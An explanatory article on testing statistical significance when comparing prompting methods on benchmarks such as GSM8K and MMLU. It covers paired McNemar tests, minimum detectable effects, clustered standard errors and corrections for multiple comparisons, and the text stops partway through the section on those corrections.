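# Statistical significance in benchmark comparisons of prompting methods

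## Benchmarks, prompting methods and what a significance test says

A prompting method is a general way of asking a language model questions, such as telling it to reason step by step before it answers. Researchers compare methods by their accuracy on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Papers often rank one method above another because of a difference of one to three percentage points, but some differences of that size are due to luck rather than a better method. A test of statistical significance estimates how easily luck alone could produce a difference that large.

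Suppose a model answers the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, once with prompt A and once with prompt B. It gets 20 more questions right with A, a lead of about 1.5 percentage points. Whether that is enough reason to switch to A depends partly on the statistics and partly on the test itself.

### The two benchmarks

Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI published GSM8K in 2021. Its questions take a few steps of arithmetic, such as working out what Peter pays for 20 popsicles at $0.25 each and four ice cream bars at $0.50 each. The model answers in its own words, and *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes the score as a count of exact matches with the official answer. A program first has to find the answer in the response. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) examined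 a grader that takes the last number it finds. For Peter's bill, it accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00". The paper found faults in about 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions as scored on the public leaderboard HELM, and more than nine in ten of these were grading faults. This is a particular problem when comparing prompts, because a prompt that happens to make the model write whole numbers can outscore another without improving the model's arithmetic. A significance test cannot reveal this, because the difference in scores is real.

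MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020, is larger and broader. It has 14,042 multiple-choice test questions in 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to virology. The grader compares the letter the model chooses with the answer key. Each question has four options, so random guessing gets about 25% right.

Many prompting studies use only 100 to 500 of these questions, mostly to save money. Testing ten prompts with five runs each would require 702,100 answers on the whole of MMLU, but only 15,000 on a sample of 300. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of whether models' written reasoning reflects what drives their answers, tested 12 models on 300 MMLU questions spread evenly over the 57 subjects. Small samples are also easier to check by hand. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*,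 inspected a random 300 GSM8K questions for errors. However, a lead of 1.5 points on 300 questions is a difference of only four or five answers, and on 100 questions a single answer is worth a whole point.

### Ceilings and faulty questions

Both benchmarks are old for this field, and the best models now answer almost every question correctly. Frontier models scored about 95% on GSM8K by January 2025, according to Vendrow and colleagues, and some developers had already stopped reporting it. In an August 2026 snapshot of CodeSOTA, a website that collects benchmark scores, Wikiel (2026) lists 99.0% for o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025. A score registry is weaker evidence than a developer's own report, but if the figure is right, each of these models misses about 13 questions, so no prompt could raise its total by 20. A lead like A's over B is possible only with models that still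 make at least that many mistakes, which in practice means older or smaller ones.

Even there, many questions leave almost no room for a better prompt to raise the score. *VERS* (2026), a study of how to steer reasoning models, reports a model that answered 1,107 of the 1,319 questions correctly in all four attempts and failed each of the other 212 at least once.

*From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that MMLU scores rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 91.8% for o1 in December 2024. For the leading models of 2026, it gives scores on SWE-bench, a test of software repair. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the top models score close to its ceiling and the differences between them are no larger than chance could produce. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 benchmarks, including GSM8K and MMLU, and found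 high or very high saturation in 29. However, its index favours a finding of saturation because it replaces the number of questions with its square root. A test of 1,319 questions therefore counts as one of about 36, and an ordinary significance test would separate models on some benchmarks that the index labels saturated.

The ceiling is uncertain because some questions are faulty. Errors in GSM8K's answer key seem to be rare. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the responses of 114 models to look for questions on which more capable models agree less often with the key. They flagged 5 of about 1,300 questions in a multiple-choice version of GSM8K. Badly written questions are much more common. One has ten stalls of cows in its first sentence and twenty in its second. Vendrow and colleagues put the share of GSM8K questions with errors at 5% in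 their introduction, but in their sample of 300 they discarded 26 (nearly 9%) as badly written and corrected the key of just one. Using the same group's annotations, Truong and colleagues count 88 invalid questions among 997, again close to 9%, and their own reviewer found 16 more under a wider definition that includes grading faults.

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) is still the standard audit of MMLU. Fourteen experts re-checked 100 questions in each subject, 5,700 in all, and the team estimated that 6.49% of the questions in the whole benchmark contain errors. Virology was the worst subject, with errors in 57% of the questions checked. The 6.49% estimate includes unclear questions and questions with no correct option or several, as well as wrong answer keys, so the share of questions with a wrong key must be lower.

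Subtracting these figures from 100 does not give the highest possible score, because a model can still give the official answer to a faulty question. A model at 99% on GSM8K must be doing so for most of the faulty questions. It may interpret an ambiguous question the way the question's author did, or the question may have been in its training data. Gema and colleagues suspected memorisation on MMLU because, in professional law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on the erroneous questions as on the sound ones.

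Faulty questions can distort a comparison if the competitors respond to them differently, although *Lie to Me* argues that they do not matter because every model faces the same ones. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 moved from third-lowest place to second-highest after GSM8K was revised. Two prompts are more alike than two models, but a self-contradictory question can be read in more than one way, and a small difference in wording can change which reading the model adopts. At a fault rate of 5 to 9%, GSM8K's test set has roughly 65 to 120 faulty questions, several times the 20 that separate A from B.

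### The prompting methods

Seven methods recur in the literature.

| Method | What the prompt does |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | It gives the question, perhaps with a short instruction, and no worked examples. |
| Few-shot | It puts several solved examples before the question. |
| Chain-of-thought | It asks for reasoning steps before the final answer, or shows examples that contain them. |
| Role | It assigns the model a persona, such as an experienced mathematics teacher. |
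| Emotional | It adds an appeal to feeling, for instance that the user's career depends on the answer. |
| Re-reading | It states the question twice, or tells the model to read it again. |
| Automatically optimised | It uses a wording that a program found by generating many candidates and keeping the one with the best score. |

A single prompt can combine several of these categories, and the distinctions between them also depend on the model. Vendrow and colleagues asked ordinary models to think step by step but left the instruction out for reasoning models, which are already trained to do so. OpenAI's guide to o1 also advised against it. Comparing chain-of-thought with zero-shot prompting on a reasoning model may therefore mean comparing two nearly identical treatments.

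A researcher must write out each of the seven methods as specific text before testing it on a model. For role prompting, this means writing a sentence about a particular persona. The exact wording is a prompt variant, as are A and B.

### What a significance test says

A test begins from a null hypothesis, here the assumption that A and B are equally good. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) gives the usual interpretation, which treats the benchmark's questions as if they came from a much larger "question universe". The two prompts are equally good if they would earn the same average score across that whole universe. The null hypothesis can therefore be true even though A did better on these 1,319 questions.

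The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. Suppose a test of the 20-question gap gave p = 0.04 (the real figure depends on how many questions the model answers correctly with only one of the two prompts). Then two equally good prompts would differ by 20 or more questions, in either direction, in 4% of such comparisons. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

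A significance test can produce two kinds of error. A false positive is a significant result when the prompts perform equally well, and a false negative is a nonsignificant result when they differ. Power is the probability that the test detects a true difference of a given size, so a test with 80% power for a two-point difference will miss a difference of that size one time in five. A confidence interval is more informative than a verdict of significant or not, because it gives a range for the true difference. A 95% interval is computed so that, over many repeated samples, 95% of such intervals would contain the true value.

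A p-value is calculated on the assumption that the prompts are equally good, so it can't measure how probable that assumption is. Many readers nonetheless take p = 0.04 to mean a 4% chance that the result is a fluke. That chance depends on how often new prompts really help. If, for example, 100 of 1,000 proposed improvements work and 900 do nothing, about 45 of the 900 will come out significant at a threshold of 0.05. If the tests have 50% power, so will about 50 of the 100 that work. Nearly half of the significant results are then flukes.

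The other common mistake is to read a non-significant result as proof that two prompts are equal. Suppose the confidence interval for A's lead runs from −1 to +4 points. The result is not significant because the interval includes zero, but the interval also includes a four-point lead, which would be a large gain by the standards of this literature. Small samples routinely produce wide intervals, so a finding of "no significant difference" on 100 questions is usually uninformative. To show that two prompts are practically equal, a researcher needs an interval that contains only differences too small to matter.

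### Three sources of variation

The luck in a comparison of prompting methods enters at three points:

1. which questions the benchmark's makers sampled;
2. which answers the model happened to give;
3. which wording stood for the method.

Standard tests account for the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. Another 1,319 problems of the same kind would have given A and B different scores, and might have reversed their order. Scale Labs in effect made a second draw when its annotators wrote GSM1k, a new set of problems designed to match GSM8K in distribution and difficulty. A random draw is still an idealisation. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks and found that only 17.1% used any random sampling of questions, so a p-value describes draws from a population of questions that has not been precisely defined.

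A language model's answers depend partly on luck because the model normally picks each word at random from a set of weighted candidates, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Anthropic splits the score on a question into two parts, the average the model would reach over endless attempts and a random remainder. Averaging the scores of several answers to each question shrinks the remainder. If the prompt asks for only a multiple-choice letter, an evaluator can often remove the remainder by using the probability the model assigns to the correct letter as the score. Most comparisons use one answer per question, in which case an ordinary significance test accounts for luck in the answers but doesn't separate it from luck in which questions were chosen.

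*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows that even the strongest models remain unstable. Its benchmark groups 544 elementary tasks into families of four close variants. The five best models got 96 to 98% of single answers right, but their average fell to 85.8% when a family counted as solved only if all 16 answers, four to each variant, were correct. If each answer had independently had a 3% chance of being wrong, the average would have fallen to about 61%, so the failures cluster in certain families. However, the benchmark includes only tasks that at least one model failed in trials, and its variants change names, layout or the order of clauses within the task, not the wording of a prompting method.

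The usual test does not account for that last kind of variation. If A tells the model to think step by step and B casts it as a mathematics teacher, the 20-question difference between their scores is evidence about those two wordings. Another researcher could have worded the same methods differently, and Bean and colleagues note that models are sensitive to minor variations in prompts. Even a benchmark of a million problems could establish that A beats B and still leave open whether chain-of-thought prompting beats role prompting, because it would test only one wording of each.

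## How large a difference a benchmark can detect

A lead of 20 questions on GSM8K can be strong evidence that prompt A is better than prompt B, or hardly any evidence, and we can't tell which from the two accuracies alone. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives formulas for calculating how strong the evidence is, starting with the uncertainty in a single score.

### The standard error of a score

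Miller treats a benchmark's n questions as independent draws from the question universe, so a prompt's score is an estimate of its average over that universe. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in this estimate, and it equals the standard deviation of the question scores divided by √n. If every answer is simply right or wrong, and a share p of them are right, this becomes

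SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

At 80% accuracy, p(1 − p) is 0.16 and the standard error is 0.4/√n. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

| Questions | Standard error at 80% accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 points | 72.2% to 87.8% |
| 200 | 2.8 points | 74.5% to 85.5% |
| 1,319 (GSM8K) | 1.1 points | 77.8% to 82.2% |
| 14,042 (MMLU) | 0.34 points | 79.3% to 80.7% |

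The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many. MMLU has more than ten times as many questions as GSM8K but is only about three times as precise. The standard error also shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%, and at 95% accuracy on GSM8K it is 0.6 points.

This standard error depends only on p and n, so any reader can calculate it from the score and the size of the benchmark. For this reason, Wang (2025) complains in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that the error bars in the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models add no information. They are also the wrong error bars for comparing two scores on the same questions.

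### Comparing two prompts on the same questions

Suppose A gets 1,075 of the 1,319 questions right (81.5%) and B gets 1,055 (80.0%). Their standard errors are 1.07 and 1.10 points. If each prompt had answered its own random set of questions, the two chance errors would be independent, and their squares would add:

SE(A − B) = √( SE(A)² + SE(B)² )

This unpaired standard error is 1.54 points, slightly more than A's lead. The p-value is 0.32, so the lead is not statistically significant by this calculation.

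However, A and B answered the same questions. Wang compares this to exams. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, the second may only have had an easier exam. If both sat the same exam, this can't explain the gap. Similarly, an easy sample of benchmark questions raises both prompts' scores and leaves the difference between them largely unchanged.

Miller therefore recommends a paired comparison, which subtracts B's score from A's on each question and takes the standard error of those n differences. The gain comes from the last term in the formula for their variance (the square of the standard deviation):

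Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance is positive when the two prompts tend to succeed on the same questions. Anthropic reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between the question scores of different frontier models. When the two accuracies are equal, a correlation of 0.3 cuts the standard error of the difference by 16%, and 0.7 cuts it by 45%. Two prompts run on the same model draw on the same knowledge, with the same gaps, so their scores probably correlate at least as strongly, unless randomness in the answers weakens the correlation.

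Wang calculates that for models with about 50% accuracy on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a difference must be 11 points to be significant in an unpaired test and typically 8 points in a paired test. The paired test requires no extra answers, but the researcher has to keep the result for each question instead of just the total.

### The McNemar test on the 20-question gap

For right-or-wrong scores, pairing takes a simple form. On each question both prompts are right, both are wrong, only A is right, or only B is right. The first two outcomes give a difference of zero. The McNemar test uses only the discordant questions, which one prompt gets right and the other gets wrong. If the prompts were equally good, each discordant question would be as likely to favour A as B, like the toss of a coin. Let b be the number that only A got right and c the number that only B got right.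 Then

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

is the lead measured in standard errors, and a z beyond 1.96 in either direction gives a p-value below 0.05. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe this as the standard test for comparing two classifiers on the same data.

A's lead fixes b − c at 20 but leaves b + c open.

| Only A right | Only B right | Discordant share | p-value | 95% confidence interval for A's lead |
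|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 3% | 0.002 | 0.6 to 2.5 points |
| 63 | 43 | 8% | 0.05 | 0.0 to 3.0 points |
| 109 | 89 | 15% | 0.16 | −0.6 to 3.6 points |

The accuracies are 81.5% and 80.0% in every row. When A wins 30 disagreements and loses 10, it wins three quarters of them, and a fair coin would rarely land heads that often in 40 tosses. When A wins 109 and loses 89, it wins 55%, which a fair coin would match fairly often in 198 tosses.

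The formula for z approximates the coin-toss probabilities with a normal curve. An exact version of the test adds up the probabilities directly and is slightly stricter. For 63 against 43, it gives a p-value of about 0.065, where the approximation gives 0.052. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found a published ranking that is significant at the 0.05 level under the approximate test but not under the exact one. On HellaSwag, a commonsense test of 10,042 questions, the model gemma-7B leads Llama-3-8B by 0.46 points, with 295 discordant questions in its favour and 249 against. The approximate test gives p = 0.049 and the exact test gives p = 0.054. The evidence is borderline under either test, so a researcher who chose the test after seeing both p-values could choose whether to report the lead as significant.

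Two accuracies alone show whether a lead is significant only when the lead is very small or very large. If prompt A gets 1,075 questions right and prompt B gets 1,055, there could be as few as 20 discordant questions, if B never succeeds where A fails, or as many as 508, if the prompts never fail on the same question. The exact p-value is about two in a million in the first case and well above 0.3 in the second. Against a prompt that scores 80% on GSM8K, a lead of five questions or fewer is never significant on the exact test, and a lead of 45 or more (3.4 points) always is. Differences of one to three points amount to 13 to 40 questions, so their significance depends on the discordant counts. Readers could run the test themselves if authors reported b and c.

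### Why overlapping error bars mislead

Two scores can differ significantly even when their error bars overlap, though many readers judge a difference by checking for overlap. A's 95% interval runs from 79.4% to 83.6% and B's from 77.8% to 82.1%, so more than half of each interval overlaps the other. The difference is still highly significant, with 30 against 10 discordant questions.

The overlap rule would be too strict even if the two scores were independent. Nicholls (2016), in *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2*, gives the example of two measurements with error bars of ±1. The error bar of their difference is ±1.41, because the squares of independent errors add, so a difference of 1.5 is significant even though the bars overlap. A large majority of the scientists Nicholls informally polled got this wrong. In a typical set of 10,000 simulation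 runs in *Contrasting Diversity Values*, pairs of 95% intervals overlapped 99.5% of the time, so the overlap rule is equivalent to a test at a threshold of roughly 0.005. Intervals of 84% came closest to matching an ordinary test at 0.05.

The overlap rule is even less reliable when two methods are tested on the same data. Nicholls points out that if their error bars are the same size, any difference could be significant, depending on the correlation. Bars that do not overlap still indicate a significant difference, whatever the correlation, but overlapping bars do not rule one out.

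### The minimum detectable effect

The same quantities show in advance what a benchmark can detect. Let d be the share of discordant questions. When the lead is small, its standard error is close to √(d/n). An observed lead has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant. If the true lead were exactly that large, chance would push the observed lead below the threshold half the time, so the power would be only 50%. For 80% power the true lead has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold. Adding the two gives the minimum detectable effect:

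MDE ≈ 2.80 × √(d / n)

With 8% discordant questions, GSM8K can detect a true difference of about 2.2 points. Rearranging the formula gives the number of questions needed to detect a chosen difference, n = 7.85 × d / MDE². Detecting a one-point difference at the same discordance requires about 6,300 questions, nearly five times as many as GSM8K has.

| Questions | 3% discordant | 8% discordant | 15% discordant |
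|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | 7.9 points | 10.9 points |
| 200 | none | 5.6 points | 7.7 points |
| 1,319 | 1.3 points | 2.2 points | 3.0 points |
| 14,042 | 0.4 points | 0.7 points | 0.9 points |

"None" appears where the formula would require a lead larger than the discordant share, which is impossible. If two prompts disagree on 3% of the questions, neither can lead by more than three points. The entry for 100 questions at 8% is barely possible, since practically all eight discordant questions would have to favour the same prompt. The normal approximation is also unreliable with so few discordant questions.

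*PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark of routing decisions in twelve languages, illustrates this limit. Its test has 322 items, and the top five systems disagree with one another on 3.6% of them on average. At the paper's stricter threshold of 0.01, the smallest detectable gap is also 3.6 points, so essentially every disagreement would have to favor the same system. The largest gap between any two of the five is 2.8 points. For a single language, with about 26 items, the smallest detectable gap between systems that disagree on 25% of the items would be 34 points, which is impossible because the gap cannot exceed the disagreement rate. The paper sensibly does not rank systems by language.

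The chance of detecting a difference rises gradually with its size, so the minimum detectable effect is not a sharp cutoff. On the full GSM8K benchmark with 8% discordance, the test would detect a true one-point difference about 25% of the time, a two-point difference 73% of the time and a three-point difference 97% of the time. Prompting papers report differences in this range. On a sample of 300 questions, the minimum detectable effect rises to 4.6 points, so the test is underpowered for the whole range.

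A benchmark has no single minimum detectable effect, because the effect it can detect depends on the discordance d. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) compares two kinds of change to a video question-answering system. Giving the model extra evidence altered few outcomes, with discordance of 2.5 to 7.5%, while choosing different video frames altered more. A three-point gain from the extra evidence was therefore better supported than a 3.5-point gain from frame selection on the same number of questions. Changes to prompts should differ in the same way. A small rewording may leave nearly all the answers unchanged, whereas switching from a bare question to chain-of-thought can correct many answers and make many others wrong. If the model samples its answers at random, even two identical prompts will disagree on some questions, which limits how low d can go.

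A researcher planning a study has to guess d. One way is to run a pilot on validation questions. Card and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between the validation and test agreement rates of all the systems submitted to SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark. Another way is to use Wang's rule of thumb, drawn from more than 100,000 pairs of models, that the paired standard error of a difference is roughly the standard error of one score. At 80% accuracy that corresponds to 16% discordant questions, close to the case of 109 against 89, and to a minimum detectable effect of about 3.1 points on GSM8K. Wang expects less noise in controlled comparisons between similar models, so 16% is a cautious starting guess for two prompts on one model.

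### Where the figure of 1,000 questions comes from

Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions. This number comes from a worked example in which detecting a three-point difference with 80% power requires 969 questions. The calculation depends on an assumption that most prompt comparisons do not meet.

With one answer per question from each competitor, Miller's sample-size formula is

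n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ_A² + σ_B²) / δ²

Here δ is the difference to detect, and ω² is the variance across questions of the gap between the competitors' long-run average scores. σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances from randomness in the answers. The example sets ω² to 1/9. It sets both σ² terms to zero, which is appropriate if the evaluator reads off the probability of the correct letter in a multiple-choice test. The result is 7.85 × (1/9) / 0.03², or about 969.

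A chain-of-thought prompt produces a sampled answer, so the σ² terms must be included. Elsewhere in the paper, Miller assumes that the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes each σ² equal to 1/6. The sum in brackets then grows from 1/9 to 4/9, and the number of questions required quadruples to about 3,900. Averaging several answers to each question shrinks the σ² terms and so reduces the number of questions required.

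Miller also makes a slip in deriving the 1/9 from two variances of 1/12 and a correlation of 0.5. Those inputs give 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12, whereas a correlation of one third would give 1/9. With 1/12, the comparison needs about 730 questions without randomness in the answers and 3,600 with it.

Neither pair of numbers carries over directly to GSM8K. The sum of 4/9 equals a discordance of 44%, which two methods produce when they average 50% and answer erratically. At 8% discordance, detecting a three-point difference takes about 700 questions, and detecting a one-point difference takes nine times as many. Whether 1,000 questions are enough therefore depends on the discordance, d, and the difference to be detected, δ.

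Miller's sample-size formula is paired, although Kotawala describes it as unpaired. Miller introduces it with the words "We assume a paired analysis", and its ω² term contains the covariance. Miller also gives an unpaired standard error, but for use when two groups publish their scores separately. Kotawala reports that the paired McNemar calculation needs fewer questions than Miller's formula, by a median factor of 2.15 across 40 comparisons, but the two formulas agree when there is one right-or-wrong answer per question. The factor of 2.15 is a fair measure of how much pairing reduces the number of questions needed compared with an unpaired analysis.

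Kotawala also shows that common power calculators can lead researchers to use too few questions. A researcher may look up the sample size for an unpaired test and then multiply it by one minus the correlation to account for pairing. For accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, the correct sample size is 1,028 questions, but three of the five formulas and tools that Kotawala tried, including G*Power, lead to 515 when used this way. These three return the size of one of two groups, so the calculation leaves out the other group's variance.

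### How often published comparisons are large enough

In 2020, Card and colleagues gave an early warning about statistical power in language research. They collected accuracy comparisons from 14 papers on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and estimated the minimum detectable effect for each task against the best system at the time. SST-2, a sentiment task with 1,821 test sentences, could detect an improvement of about 1.0 point, but the average improvement that papers claimed on it was 0.6 points. On the paraphrase task MRPC, with 1,725 sentence pairs, the figures were 1.6 and 0.6. Most of the papers reported no significance test on the test set, and the team rarely had the systems' answers to individual questions, so they used regressions to predict how such tests would have turned out. They estimated that only 46% of the reported improvements had adequate power and that about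 51% would have been significant.

Low power hides real improvements and, as Card and colleagues stress, inflates the ones that reach significance. Suppose A's true lead on GSM8K is one point and 8% of the questions are discordant. Only an observed lead of more than 1.5 points is significant, so every significant result in A's favour overstates that lead by at least half. A journal or reader that considers only significant results will therefore see only exaggerated ones.

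Kotawala did a similar check with better data, the question-by-question results behind two public leaderboards. The first set covers five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks, including GSM8K, for a total of 40 pairwise comparisons. Kotawala counts a comparison as unresolved if the benchmark has too few questions to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. Of the 40 comparisons, 11 were unresolved. These were all seven gaps of up to two points and four of the ten gaps between two and five points. Every gap above five points was resolved.

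The second set is the top ten models on a leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Even with 12,032 questions, the benchmark did not distinguish four of the nine pairs of adjacent models.

"Unresolved" covers more results than "not significant" because it applies to any gap smaller than 2.80 standard errors, which means any p-value above about 0.005. One of the four MMLU-Pro pairs has a p-value of 0.007, which most researchers would report as significant. The other three have p-values of 0.10, 0.58 and 0.85. Kotawala acknowledges that for a single pair the label adds nothing to the p-value. It is more useful for choosing the size of the next study, and it worked for that purpose when Kotawala tested it on real data. For each of three pairs with gaps between 6 and 10 points, Kotawala drew 1,000 random samples of the prescribed size, and the McNemar test found the difference in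 80 to 83% of them.

These comparisons were between models. Two prompts on one model may have fewer discordant questions, which would make small gaps easier to detect. Still, the pattern by gap size is discouraging for prompting research, where most claims concern differences of one to three points and many samples are far smaller.

### Questions that come in groups

All the formulas so far assume that the benchmark's makers drew each question independently. Many benchmarks break this assumption. DROP, a reading-comprehension test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misreads a passage may get several questions about it wrong, so a second question about the same passage gives less new information than a question about a new one. MGSM's 2,500 questions are translations of 250 problems.

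A clustered standard error allows for this by adding a term for every pair of questions within the same group. If scores within a group are unrelated, the extra terms roughly cancel, leaving the ordinary standard error. If the scores are perfectly correlated, each group counts as a single question. Using Anthropic's models, Miller found that clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP and from 0.86 to 1.62 on MGSM. On RACE-H, which has about three questions per passage, it rose by only a tenth. The threefold increase on DROP means that its 9,622 questions give about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

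When two prompts are compared, the clustering that matters is in the score differences, and Miller gives a version of the formula for that. GSM8K's problems share no passages, but on MMLU a prompt can easily help in some subjects and hurt in others. A mathematics teacher persona might raise scores in algebra and lower them in law, and the overall difference would then depend heavily on the mix of subjects.

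Kotawala tested this on MMLU-Pro by treating its 14 subject categories as clusters, and the number of unresolved neighbours rose from four of nine to six. The models in fourth and fifth place are 6.6 points apart, and the ordinary formula requires 433 questions to separate them. Clustering raises the requirement to 13,621 because the gap comes largely from particular subjects. The correlation of the differences within a subject is only 0.036, but the categories average 859 questions each, so the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (859 − 1) × 0.036, or roughly 31. The gap still has a p-value of about 0.009 after the correction.

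The count of six depends on the choice of clusters. It was five when Kotawala split each subject in two, and nine when the clusters were four bands of difficulty. Random clusters gave four again, as they should.

*When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) argues that correlated results within groups are not a sufficient reason to adjust standard errors. It treats clustering as a matter of study design. Anthropic similarly advises clustering on whatever unit the benchmark's makers drew at random, such as the passage. Nobody draws test questions in bands of difficulty, so the count of nine has little practical meaning. Whether to cluster by subject depends on the claim. If the claim is that A beats B on this fixed list of subjects, the ordinary standard error is reasonable. If the claim is that A is better for academic questions in general,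 the subjects are themselves a small sample, and the clustered standard error is appropriate.

### Does a fixed benchmark need inference at all?

One can object to significance testing here because a benchmark is a fixed set of questions, not a sample. On this view, A answered 20 more GSM8K questions correctly than B, and there is nothing left to infer. Kotawala accepts that a hypothesis test has no purpose if there is no larger population behind the questions.

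The objection applies to fewer prompt comparisons than it seems to, because many do not use the whole benchmark. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) treats the benchmark as a fixed set but still computes confidence intervals, because its method gives the model only some of the questions and has to estimate the score on the rest. For a random sample of 300 MMLU questions, treating the benchmark as fixed multiplies the ordinary standard error by √(1 − 300/14,042), or about 0.99. This correction makes practically no difference until the sample is a large part of the benchmark. The model's answers also vary randomly between runs, so another run on the same 1,319 questions could turn a lead of 20 into one of 12.

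NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes two targets for a full benchmark. Benchmark accuracy is performance on exactly the questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is performance on the broader universe of similar questions. The usual standard error is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy, so the objection is right about benchmark accuracy. NIST notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, and it leaves the choice of target to the evaluator, who should state it.

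A paper that recommends a prompting method is for people who will ask other questions, so it should usually treat the benchmark's questions as a sample. Wang gives two cases in which only the specific questions matter, a driving test whose questions are public and a famous open problem that someone wants solved. Wang also shows how treating the questions as fixed can mislead, using two models whose fixed answers to 100 true-or-false questions are no better than guesses. If one gets 50 right and the other 52, the second will score higher every time someone repeats the test on this set. But a guesser's score typically varies by five questions from one set of 100 to the next, so the second model's lead of two is no reason to expect it to lead on new questions.

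In *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, Li (2026) argues that a ranking describes the population of questions that the benchmark's construction keeps. This answers a sharper form of the objection, which accepts the wish to generalise but holds that nobody knows what the population is, since so few benchmark makers sample at random. The makers of some newer benchmarks remove every candidate question that too many models in a panel answer correctly, so comparisons on the remaining questions describe questions that are hard for such models. Li compared rankings on the MMLU questions kept in MMLU-Pro. Where two models reversed order more often than a matched reference would predict, the reversals were concentrated among models near chance performance and among descendants of Llama 2.

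A significant lead for A on GSM8K is therefore evidence that A would also do better on other school problems like those Cobbe and colleagues collected. None of these standard errors includes the additional uncertainty of using A for tax questions.

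## What happens when many prompts are compared

A threshold of 0.05 limits the risk of a false positive in one comparison, but prompting papers usually report more than one. They compare several methods, often on several benchmarks, and each additional test raises the probability that at least one result will be significant by chance.

### How false positives accumulate

Suppose a researcher compares A and B on nine unrelated benchmarks, and the two are equally good on all of them. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly showing no significant difference. The chance that all nine do so is 0.95⁹, or 63%, which leaves a 37% chance of at least one false positive. Statisticians call this probability the family-wise error rate.

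The multiplication is valid only if the tests are independent. If the researcher instead compares nine new prompts with one baseline on the same questions, all nine tests depend on the same baseline score. If that score is low by chance, every new prompt looks better, so false positives tend to occur together. With ten equally good prompts, the family-wise error rate of these nine tests is about 27%.

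Ten prompts can also be compared in 45 pairs. The independence formula gives a family-wise error rate of 1 − 0.95⁴⁵, or 90%, but the 45 differences are not independent because they come from only ten scores. Suppose the scores have independent chance errors with the same standard error, σ. The difference between two scores then has a standard error of √2 × σ, and it is significant when it exceeds 1.96 × √2 × σ, or 2.77σ. If any pair differs by that much, the highest and lowest scores do too. The family-wise error rate is therefore the probability that the range of the ten scores exceeds 2.77σ.

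This range, measured in units of σ, follows the studentized range distribution. For ten prompts it averages 3.08 and exceeds 2.77 about 63% of the time. These figures also hold if the errors are all equally correlated, because the shared part cancels out of every difference. A researcher who tests all pairs of ten equally good prompts will therefore usually find at least one significant difference.

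### Four ways to correct

In *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives*, Ali, Ahmed and Azim (2026) tested 19 models on the same 546 symptom descriptions and ran McNemar tests on four pairs. The p-values show how the usual corrections differ. Two of the models below are chatbots and the other three are classifiers trained for the task, but the arithmetic would be the same for prompts.

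| Pair | Discordant questions | Raw p | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM and Bi-LSTM | 51 to 22 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Gemini and Grok | 17 to 6 | 0.035 | 0.139 | 0.104 | 0.069 |
| XLM-RoBERTa and Grok | 28 to 39 | 0.222 | 0.887 | 0.444 | 0.296 |
| SVM and XLM-RoBERTa | 31 to 38 | 0.470 | 1.000 | 0.470 | 0.470 |

The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. With four tests, this is the same as lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.05/4, or 0.0125. Each test then has at most a 1.25% risk of a false positive, so the family-wise error rate (the chance of at least one false positive) is at most 5%, however the tests are related.

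Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee and never has less power. It multiplies the smallest p-value by four. If that result is significant, a false positive could still occur in only three tests, so the procedure multiplies the next p-value by three, and so on until a result is not significant. Gemini's lead over Grok has a raw p-value of 0.035, which becomes 0.104, so Ali and colleagues do not count it as significant.

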